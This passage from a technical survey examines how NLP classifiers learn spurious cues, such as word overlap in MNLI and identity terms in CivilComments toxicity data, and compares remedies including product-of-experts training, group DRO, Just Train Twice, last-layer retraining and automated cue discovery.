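| MNLI with overlap balanced | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

Since the average did not rise, they doubt that overlap was the main cause of the failure. But the gap between the two classes shrank from 65 points to 30, so the model's preference for "entailed" did weaken. Its ability to tell the classes apart did not improve, since removing a misleading cue from the data does not teach the model a correct basis for its answers.

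### A few hundred counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these pairs by learning a separate rule about negation, without giving up the overlap rule.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 such pairs. By either count, the pairs make up less than 0.2% of the training data, but they mattered a great deal. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on MNLI.

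| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Better pretraining helped models resist the word-overlap cue because it let them learn more from the few training examples that contradict it. Tu and colleagues tested this by removing the non-entailed training pairs with the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS, and most of the advantage of better pretraining disappeared. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

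The counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Developers commonly stop training when the in-distribution score levels off, which is too early for the model to learn the counterexamples fully.

The number of counterexamples needed depends on the pattern. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The Quora training set has 247 counterexamples, which are pairs of questions that use the same words but differ in meaning. The challenge set, PAWS, consists of pairs with high word overlap, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. BERT-base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, so pretraining hardly helped.

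PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each challenge set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly on PAWS, to about 90% with almost 12,000 examples. Delbari and Pilehvar's probe also scored low on PAWS, at 61.4% compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels, so the encoder itself hardly separates the classes. Lovering and colleagues' rule, that a model needs more counterexamples when the task feature is harder to extract, would predict the slower learning on PAWS.

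Training BERT-base on related datasets at the same time raised its score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. The score fell to 38.2% when Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random examples. The extra datasets, like pretraining, mainly helped the model use counterexamples that the target data already contained.

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, look for counterexamples without knowing the cue. They select the examples that a model learns and then forgets during training, or never learns, and fine-tune a second time on only those examples.

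### Training alongside a model of the cue

A developer who knows the cue can also use a second model to account for it during training. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) does this in three steps.

1. They train a small bias-only model that sees nothing but the cue. For HANS, its inputs were measures of word overlap, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.
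2. They freeze this model and train the main model with it. For each example they multiply the two models' probabilities label by label, rescale the products to add up to 1, and compute the loss from the result. Only the main model's weights change.
3. They discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone on new texts.

With p(y) for the main model's probability of label y and b(y) for the bias-only model's, the combined probability is

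p̂(y) = p(y) b(y) / Σₖ p(k) b(k).

This is called a product of experts. Its justification resembles the version of Bayes' theorem that Yang and colleagues use to separate task features from attributes. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent given the label, and all labels are equally common, the correct probability of a label is proportional to its probability given the cue times its probability given the rest of the text. Since b supplies the first factor, training encourages the main model to learn only the second.

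The effect on training is easiest to see with two labels. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, write out the loss for this case. Its gradient with respect to the main model's score has the size

1 − p̂(correct label).

Suppose 100 training pairs have high word overlap, and 95 of them are labeled as entailment. The bias-only model gives each of the 100 pairs a 0.95 probability of entailment. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each pair 0.5.

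| Pairs | Combined probability of the correct label | Gradient per pair, product of experts | Gradient per pair, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 entailed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 not entailed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In standard training, the 95 entailed pairs push the score for "entailed" up by 95 × 0.5 = 47.5, and the five others push it down by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The net push is 45, so the model learns to predict entailment from overlap. With the product of experts, each group pushes by 4.75 and the two cancel out. The main model can then lower its loss only by using a feature that distinguishes the five pairs from the 95.

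The counterexamples also influence training for longer. When the main model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a counterexample's correct label, the gradient in standard training is only 0.1. In the product, the combined probability of that label is still 0.32, so the gradient is 0.68.

### What the ensembles achieved

Clark and colleagues compared this product with two alternatives on BERT. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b(correct label), without combining any predictions. The learned mixture raises b(y) to a power g(x). The main model computes this power for each text and can use it to ignore the bias-only model where the cue is unreliable.

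| Training method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Learned mixture | 84.3 | 64.0 |

All three methods improved on standard training, and the simplest, reweighting, did best. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so the order of the three is uncertain. Reweighting did worse on most of their other tasks. It has little effect when nearly all examples follow the cue to the same degree.

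The learned mixture addresses a fault in the product, which assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by planting two tokens in MNLI hypotheses, one that usually indicated the label and another that showed when the first was unreliable. Trained with the product, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution where the first token was unreliable. In those cases it assigned the label indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5%, when the correct figure was 33%. With the learned mixture, the average was 34.5%. But the main model can also set g(x), the weight on the bias-only model, close to zero everywhere and learn the cue itself. A penalty prevents this, though Clark and colleagues had to choose its strength on the test data.

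Sanh and colleagues removed the need to know the cue in advance. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million weights, as the weak model and fine-tuned it on the same MNLI pairs as the main model. They expected such a small model to learn little beyond the cues, and on HANS it correctly classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs but only 0.4% of the others. They then read 1,000 training examples that it had got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation word, and in another 43%, it had predicted entailment when the premise and hypothesis had high word overlap.

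Training BERT-base in a product of experts with a weaker model, TinyBERT, raised its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on entailed pairs and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. The method fails if the weak model is too capable. When the weak model had 41 million weights, the main model was right on 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MNLI accuracy was 28%. The weak model had already solved most of the task, so the main model learned mainly from the exceptions.

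This is an extreme case of a general drawback, which is that examples that can be solved with the cue alone contribute little to training, even though they also contain task features that the main model should learn. The gains are also modest compared with those from a better pretrained model. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-large with standard fine-tuning reached 71.4% on HANS, more than any of these methods achieved with BERT-base, and it also did better on MNLI.

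### Adding examples that contradict the cue

Developers can also change the data, but deleting the examples whose label matches a cue is risky, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue to those labels.

In counterfactual data augmentation, someone edits a text just enough to change its correct label, and the developer trains the model on both versions. The features that the edit leaves unchanged then appear with two different labels, so they no longer predict either one. Joshi and He found in 2022 that the method can fail when the edits cover too few of the features that determine the label. A model may then learn the features that editors changed and neglect the rest.

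McCoy and colleagues found a related problem when they added new examples instead of edited ones. They generated 30,000 pairs from all the HANS templates and added them to MNLI, and BERT trained on the combined data scored about 100% on HANS. They then withheld some templates from the added data and tested BERT on those.

| Withheld template | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI (%) | With other HANS templates added (%) |
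|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object exchanged | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause on the subject | Not entailed | 1 | 93 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | Not entailed | 39 | 8 |
| Passive premise, active hypothesis | Entailed | 100 | 0 |

The first two rows show real transfer, but in the last row the added data made BERT worse. Before, BERT had always recognized that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". The added examples were meant to break one cue, but they contained passive premises only in pairs that were not entailed, and BERT apparently learned a new cue, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

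### Model-written edits

Human edits are expensive, so Román Jaimes had language models write them. The first step is to find word pairs that give away a label. Each word pair w and label l gets the score

log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

Using the logarithm of the count keeps very common pairs such as "in the" from dominating the list. "Nobody is" ranked first for contradiction. It occurs in 1,784 SNLI hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions.

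For hypotheses containing a high-scoring word pair, GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premise to change the label but kept the hypothesis the same. For example, when the hypothesis was "The boys are outside", it edited the premise to move two boys on a trampoline indoors. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted. In the resulting pairs, "nobody is" occurs with contradiction exactly half the time.

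Román Jaimes then continued training two copies of an ELECTRA-Small model that had already been trained on SNLI. The first copy was trained only on 14,631 pairs of original and edited examples. The second was also trained on 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples, redrawn for each pass through the data, a method Román Jaimes calls dynamic balanced sampling. The test set was 468 original-edit pairs built from SNLI's validation data. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model labels both examples correctly.

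| Training | SNLI accuracy (%) | Accuracy on edited pairs (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then originals and edits | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then originals, edits and fresh SNLI examples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Both versions gained 17.5 points of consistency, but mixing in ordinary examples reduced the loss on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0.

The first row also gives evidence about whether the full model uses the cue. A classifier that ignores the premise must give both versions of a pair the same label, so its consistency is zero. ELECTRA-Small's consistency was 63.5% before any remedy, so it clearly used the premise in most cases. Together with its accuracy of 81.6%, this implies that it got exactly one version right in about 36% of the pairs and neither in less than 1%. A model could produce this pattern by giving the same answer when the premise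 changes, or by reading ordinary captions well and machine-edited ones poorly. The paper does not give separate scores for originals and edits.

The improvement is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the same pipeline produced the training and test edits from overlapping lists of word pairs. The model may have learned how GPT-5 mini edits captions. No edit has the label "neutral", so any recognisable trace of editing would be a cue that the label is not neutral. Román Jaimes tested only on SNLI and these edited pairs, not on HANS. The method selects word pairs in the hypothesis, so it does not control for word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

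## Toxic comments: identity terms as cues

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people posted online. Someone who attacks a group usually names it, so words such as "Muslim" or "gay" are more frequent in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on such comments may then flag harmless comments that mention the group. This cue comes from what people argue about, whereas the cues in natural language inference came from the habits of crowd workers who wrote sentences on request.

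### The CivilComments dataset

Most research on this cue uses data from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the company closed in 2017 and made its 1.8 million comments public, and about ten annotators then rated the toxicity of each one. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing distribution shift, includes about 450,000 of them under the name CivilComments. A comment counts as toxic if most of its annotators called it toxic.

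Annotators also marked whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They did not mark the identity of the comment's author. For each identity, the toxic comments that mention it form one group and the non-toxic comments form another, for a total of 16. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none is in no group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups.

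According to counts in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), 16.4% of the training comments that mention at least one of these identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. A mention therefore roughly doubles the probability of toxicity, but about five in six comments with a mention are not toxic, so the cue alone would not justify the label "toxic". It matters in borderline cases, especially for identities more strongly linked to the label.

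Of the test comments that mention a Black identity, 31.5% are toxic, so their odds of toxicity are about 5.4 times those of comments that mention no identity. Suppose a comment mentions a Black identity, and the rest of its wording alone would give it a 30% probability of being toxic. A classifier that treats the mention as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 5.4, which raises the probability to 70%, and flags the comment.

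### What average accuracy hides

The WILDS researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT on these comments with standard training. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. The average is less impressive than it looks, since a classifier that called every comment non-toxic would score about 89%. Small groups also hardly affect the average. Of the 133,782 test comments, 520 are toxic and mention other religions, and getting all 520 wrong would lower average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

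However, the 56.0% is not clear evidence that the model relies on identity terms, because DistilBERT did worse on toxic comments in general, which make up only 11% of the training data. When the researchers sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, without using identity annotations, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also concludes that the scarcity of toxic comments is the main imbalance in this test.

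The influence of identity terms is easier to see in models trained with toxic and non-toxic comments given equal influence. The table lists these models' accuracy for each identity, ordered by the share of comments mentioning that identity that are toxic.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share of test comments (%) | Accuracy on non-toxic comments (%) | Accuracy on toxic comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
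| Christian | 9.4 | 92.6 | 69.2 |
| Female | 13.8 | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Other religions | 14.9 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Male | 15.4 | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Muslim | 23.3 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| LGBTQ | 27.5 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| White | 28.2 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| Black | 31.5 | 72.2 | 79.6 |

The more often an identity occurs in toxic comments, the more often the models wrongly flag harmless comments that mention it, with one small exception. They flag 7% of the harmless comments that mention Christians and 28% of those that mention a Black identity. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) also had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on the latter group.

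A classifier that treats identity terms as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in how hard comments about each group are to classify. The WILDS researchers point out that annotators may disagree more about comments on some groups, which would make those labels noisier. Counterfactual edits that change only the identity term would help separate the two explanations.

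### Minimising the worst group's loss

Small groups have little influence on standard training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the classifier f that minimises

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. In the earlier example of 2,000 film reviews, the 100 formal positive reviews contribute 5% of the average loss. Under group DRO, they determine the whole objective for as long as their average loss is the highest. In practice, the training program gradually shifts weight towards groups with high losses. It therefore needs to know the group of every training example.

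Group DRO fails if the model can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with BERT on MNLI. They formed six groups from the three labels and the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. When BERT trained until it fitted the data, it reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, but its worst-group test accuracy was only 65.7% with standard training and 66.4% with group DRO.

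Early stopping greatly improved group DRO's worst-group accuracy, to 77.7%, while standard training stayed at 66.0%. Average accuracy was 81.4% with group DRO and 82.8% with standard training. A stronger penalty on large weights worked well on images but did not help on MNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant the developer chooses and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because models generalise less well from small groups. On MNLI this term is 6.7 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

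Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so the WILDS researchers had to simplify the 16 groups of CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 69.1% with only the two labels as groups, and 70.0% with four groups based on the label and whether the comment mentioned a Black identity. Using all 512 combinations of the label and the eight identities gave similar results. Identity annotations thus improved worst-group accuracy by at most a point over label balancing alone. The four-group versions were slightly more accurate on comments mentioning a Black identity, but less accurate on some other groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention an LGBTQ identity.

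### Training twice

Annotating every training comment for identity is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid it by using a first model's mistakes in place of group labels. They train a model in the standard way for a limited time and collect the set E of training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model from the start to minimise

λ Σ ℓᵢ (examples in E) + Σ ℓᵢ (all other examples),

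with λ greater than 1. If the first model has learned a cue, E should contain many examples that contradict it. The first model has to stop early, since a model that fitted all its training data would leave E empty. Sanh and colleagues use a small model's mistakes in a similar way.

On MNLI, E contained the expected examples. Neutral pairs with a negation were 2.2 times as frequent in E as in the training data, and contradictions with a negation were a fifth as frequent.

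On CivilComments, the second stage may have mostly just balanced the toxic and non-toxic labels. E contained 96.9% of the training examples from the worst group, which made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of E. These figures imply that E held about 11% of all training comments, which is also the share of toxic comments, so the first model may have called nearly every comment non-toxic. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset.

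Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a validation set to choose λ and the length of the first stage. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on one image dataset and from 81.1% to 40.6% on another. The validation set can be small (119 labelled images were enough on the first dataset), but a developer must still know which cue to label.

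### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both change how the whole model is trained. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) instead keep the encoder from standard training and replace only the head, a method they call deep feature reweighting.

1. Fine-tune BERT on all the training data in the standard way, without group labels.
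2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder. Run held-out examples through it and store the vectors that the old head would have received, rescaled so that each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Build a balanced set from these examples by keeping the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group. In CivilComments, a comment that belongs to several groups counts towards the smallest of them.
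4. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced set, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are few examples for the number of features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced set, identity mentions are equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments, so giving them weight does not improve the new head's predictions. The encoder can still represent these mentions.

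| Method | Use of group labels | CivilComments, worst group (%) | CivilComments, average (%) | MNLI, worst group (%) | MNLI, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 55.6 | 92.1 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 69.3 | 91.1 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 69.9 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Training the head and choosing settings | 70.1 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 82.1 |

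Last-layer retraining matched group DRO on CivilComments and came within 3 points of it on MNLI, with a small fraction of the compute. It also had the lowest average accuracy on CivilComments, almost 5 points below standard training. Part of the gain on this dataset must again come from balancing the labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that the choice of class-balancing method affects worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy.

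It is important to fit the new head to held-out data. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it to a balanced part of the training data instead, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments reached only 58.0%. The encoder had already been fitted to those examples, including the rare ones, so their features no longer resembled those of new examples from the same groups.

In a harsher test, they removed the training comments that contradict the cue, leaving only toxic comments that mentioned an identity and harmless comments that did not. The fine-tuned model's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%. Fitting a new head to balanced data that included the removed kinds of comment raised it to 66.5%, with the encoder unchanged. So even a model that relies almost completely on identity terms can have features that distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

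Most of the linear probes in earlier sections used the pretrained encoder, but here the encoder has already been fully fine-tuned on the biased data. The success of last-layer retraining is therefore not a reason to skip fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning adds to the features

Izmailov and colleagues compared frozen features from the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders of each model on MNLI by retraining the last layer on balanced data. They also trained a last layer to predict the cue, which was whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The scores are worst-group accuracies. Guessing would give about 33% for the three labels and 50% for the cue.

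| What the new last layer predicts | BERT-base | BERT-large | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, before fine-tuning (%) | 37.4 | 34.4 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Label, after fine-tuning (%) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Cue, before fine-tuning (%) | 69.9 | 57.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 |
| Cue, after fine-tuning (%) | 83.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 |

Fine-tuning made both the label and the cue easier to predict from the features. Probe scores rose by 23 to 42 points for the label and by 2 to 23 points for the cue. For the two BERT models, a probe on the pretrained features predicted the label hardly better than guessing, so most of the information the retrained head used had become accessible only through fine-tuning.

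This result qualifies the idea that fine-tuning destroys useful features, because on MNLI fine-tuning mostly built them, even though the training data contained a strong cue. The result does not refute Kumar and colleagues, whose theory concerns inputs unlike any in the training data, whereas Izmailov and colleagues tested on sentence pairs from the same source and changed only the balance of the groups. An encoder could become better at representing these pairs and worse at representing text from elsewhere. The test also uses only the vector that feeds the last layer, so a low score before fine-tuning doesn't show that the information was missing from the rest of the network.

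The pattern does not hold on every dataset. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, fine-tuning barely improved the task features of most models. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, the cue often became harder to decode.

Izmailov and colleagues also asked whether group DRO learns better features than standard training or only a better classification head. They divided CivilComments into four groups, based on the label and whether the comment mentions any identity, so their scores are higher than those for 16 groups.

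| Training method | CivilComments, original head (%) | CivilComments, retrained head (%) | MNLI, original head (%) | MNLI, retrained head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 80.4 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

With a retrained head, the two methods differ by less than 2 points on either dataset. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from how the head weights the features. Sampling the two labels equally and stopping early also reached 78.9% on CivilComments without retraining.

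A better pretrained model improved the results more than a better training method did. DeBERTa-large scored 81.2% on the worst MNLI group with standard fine-tuning alone, higher than BERT-base scored with any of these remedies. Tu and colleagues found the same for word overlap.

### Objections to last-layer retraining

A new head can use only the information that reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network may discard useful information before that layer, so they let the new head choose features from every layer. In their tests, all on images, this raised worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points on CelebA and 2.4 on a skin-lesion dataset, but lowered it by 1.9 on Waterbirds. Most of the chosen features came from the later layers. The loss of information seems real but limited, and nobody has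 shown that it is similar in text classifiers.

Some features may also mix the cue with the task. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs in which coloured patches on the skin occurred only beside benign lesions. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, and set 96% of that layer's weights to zero. Le and colleagues found that some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The retrained model still responded somewhat to patches, so a good worst-group score does not prove that a model ignores the cue. This evidence comes from a few heat maps, which can be inaccurate.

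The need for balanced data is the most practical obstacle. Someone has to name the cue, label it in held-out data and find enough examples that contradict it. The CivilComments validation set has 45,180 comments, but probably fewer than 200 are toxic and mention other religions, and the size of the smallest group limits how many comments can be used from each of the others. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods need such labels to choose their settings, so a developer who has labeled data may as well train on it. Later work reduces the need for labels by finding the groups automatically.

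### Do generative classifiers avoid the cue?

The classifiers above are discriminative, meaning they estimate p(y | x), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the probability of the text given each label, and chooses the label with the highest p(x | y) p(y). To build one from GPT-2, a developer puts the label in front of each training text and trains the model to predict the whole sequence. The model then classifies a new text by scoring it once with each label in front.

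Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generative text classifiers avoid shortcuts and concluded that they do not, in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Other researchers, working mostly with images, have argued that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they must model the whole input and not only the feature that separates the labels most easily. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues reason that the whole input includes the cue. If most positive reviews are casual, the model learns to give casual text a higher probability under the positive label, and a formal positive review gets a low probability under its correct label.

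Earlier comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers often used different architectures for each, so Kasa and colleagues began with artificial data and two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 weights). Each example had a number related to the task, a number that matched the label 90% of the time, and several numbers of pure noise. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy. With more noise, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's hardly changed. Two small transformers gave the same ranking.

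In this test, the values of the cue cluster around two points for each label, but the generative networks model each number with a single bell curve. Part of their failure may come from this poor fit rather than from the generative approach itself.

In a test with real text, Kasa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite film-review sentences in the style of Shakespeare or in Generation Z slang, and made style predict sentiment. When style matched the label in 90% of training examples, BERT and generative GPT-2 both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2.

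On CivilComments, they also tested "pseudo-generative" versions, which learn to predict the text as well as the label but put the label at the end, so the model reads the comment and then predicts the label in one step. One version uses GPT-2, and the other uses a BERT-style model that fills in a hidden label. The small, medium and large models had no pretraining. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

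| Classifier | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) | Pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, generative | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| BERT-style, pseudo-generative | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

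Generative GPT-2 did worse than BERT on the worst group at every size. Kasa and colleagues interpret this as stronger reliance on identity terms, but the figures don't establish that. The two scores of 0.0% almost certainly come from models that labeled every comment non-toxic, since their accuracy and F1 exactly match what such a model would score. A model that gives every comment the same label isn't using identity terms. The other low scores may also reflect missed toxic comments in general, and the paper does not give results for each group.

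The models compared on CivilComments also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the comparison uses one random seed. The evidence that generative classifiers are not naturally immune to shortcuts therefore comes mainly from the artificial data and the rewritten reviews. Kasa and colleagues argue only that generative training does not guarantee this immunity, not that generative classifiers are always worse, so developers still have to measure worst-group accuracy. The label's position may matter as much as the training objective. Moving it from the front of the text to the end raised the large GPT-2 model's worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 54.0%.

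## Finding cues automatically and testing whether the model uses them

Most remedies described so far require someone to name the cue first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to do this instead. The procedure looks for possible cues, checks which ones predict a label, tests whether a particular classifier uses them, and uses the results to retrain the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, mainly with MNLI and CivilComments. Word overlap, one of the cues it found in MNLI, illustrates each stage.

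### From 625 candidate patterns to ten

GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that is either true or false for any pair. One version of word overlap counts the distinct words the two sentences share, divides by the length of the shorter sentence, and is true if the result exceeds 0.5. For "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", the result is 1. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code and returned faulty lines to GPT-4o for correction. Removing duplicates and code that still failed left 172 of the 625 candidates.

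The next stage measures how strongly each pattern is tied to a label. The measure is the odds ratio: the odds that the pattern is true among pairs with the label, divided by the same odds among all other pairs. The overlap pattern is true for 38.7% of entailed pairs and, judging by its reported precision, about 16.5% of the others. Its odds ratio is therefore

(0.387 / 0.613) / (0.165 / 0.835) ≈ 3.2.

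With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such comparisons, and about 26 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and required each association to appear in two separate parts of the 5,000 pairs. They then dropped redundant patterns and kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

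Three of the ten cues are versions of word overlap, which predicts entailment. Six involve negation or absolute words such as "always" and "never", which predict contradiction. The other is a long hypothesis, which predicts "neutral". Researchers had described all three kinds of cue by 2019, and their papers are very likely in GPT-4o's training data. Finding these cues again is therefore only weak evidence that the procedure can find unknown ones.

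### From correlation to use

An odds ratio describes the data and shows only that a classifier could profit from a pattern. To find out whether it does, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at pairs where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. If the classifier predicts "entailed" more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to a stricter test:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same.
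2. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B works out the label of the new pair without being told the old one. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
3. The classifier scores both versions. For word overlap, the change is

Δp = p(entailed | edited pair) − p(entailed | original pair).

4. The pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

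Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing the overlap pattern from 188 pairs lowered the probability of entailment by 13.2 points on average, and both models passed the test.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava did not confirm it for either model, and they take it as an example of a strong correlation that the models don't use. But removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points for the general negation pattern, which they did confirm. The main difference is that they had 27 usable pairs for this pattern and 421 for general negation. By their calculation, a test on 27 pairs had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. Repeating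 the test with three training runs doesn't solve this, because all the runs used the same edited pairs.

A difference between BERT and RoBERTa is more convincing. One pattern combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Removing this pattern from 78 pairs lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 6.8 points but hardly affected RoBERTa's.

### Keeping the cue and changing the label

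In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) had already used the opposite kind of edit to test whether a model relies on cues that correlate with the label. They chose SNLI examples whose label a simpler classifier had guessed correctly, in most cases from the hypothesis alone. They rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. RoBERTa gave the new label for 73% of the 300 edited pairs, but for only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailed. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on cues in part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset.

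A model can use both the premise and a cue, so testing for each requires a separate change to the input, either changing the premise or removing the cue.

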